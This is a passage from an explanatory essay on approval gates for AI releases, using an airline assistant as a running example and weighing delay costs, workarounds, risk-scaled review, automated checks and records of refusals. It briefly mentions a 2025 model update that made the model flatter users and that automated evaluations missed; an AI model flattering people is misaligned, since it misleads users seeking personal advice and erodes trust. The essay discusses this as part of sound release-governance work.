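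Delaying a release can also hurt people. Suppose the airline's call centre answers 600 questions a month about bereavement fares and gets 6% wrong, while the assistant would get 3% wrong. Delaying the assistant by a month would cause 18 extra wrong answers. Nobody will blame the gate for them, because they look like ordinary mistakes by staff. People who approve releases hear about harm caused by the systems they approve but rarely about harm caused by delays, so they have a reason to be too cautious.

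Gates can also delay repairs. OpenAI's change to the system prompt on a Sunday night in April 2025, made to reduce flattery, was also a release. If a board had needed to approve it on Wednesday, the fix would have reached users three days later. An organisation needs a fast way to withdraw a feature or return to an approved version, with the full review afterwards.

People also avoid slow gates. Google found this with its launch reviews long before current AI systems. At the airline, a team might describe a new refund feature as a "configuration change", or staff might paste passengers' emails into a public chatbot because the approved one is still under review. The gate then has a clean record but covers less and less of what people use.

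One response is to scale the scrutiny to the possible consequences. DORA's finding on high-risk changes suggests that this at least avoids the delays, though it didn't reduce failures either. OpenAI applied the idea to access in its release plan for GPT-6 Astra, which limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers at first.

The consequences of a change are hard to know beforehand. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle and concluded afterwards that no launch is "small". It had judged the update by how much the model would change, and should have paid more attention to how many people used the model for personal advice. The airline should sort changes by who could be hurt, how many and how badly, regardless of the size of the edit.

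Another is to **automate whatever a program can check**, such as whether the tested version matches the live one, whether the refund tool is disconnected and whether an acceptance has expired. This takes minutes and leaves reviewers more time for questions that need judgement. Reviewers are still needed because automated checks can miss problems, as they did with GPT-4o, whose automated evaluations looked good even though some people who had talked to the model noticed a problem.

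Organisations should also record refusals as carefully as approvals, including the reason, the scores, the cost of the delay and what the team found when it investigated. Suppose that in a year the airline reviews 40 releases at its gate and refuses eight. The team confirms a serious fault in five of those and finds nothing wrong with the other three. Of the 32 approved releases, two later fail. The gate therefore caught five of seven faulty releases and delayed three of 33 sound ones, and the airline can decide whether that was worth the money.

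These numbers are small, and one is less certain than it looks because a refused release never carries passengers. Someone must judge from tests whether its fault was serious, and the team that wanted to launch may well disagree.
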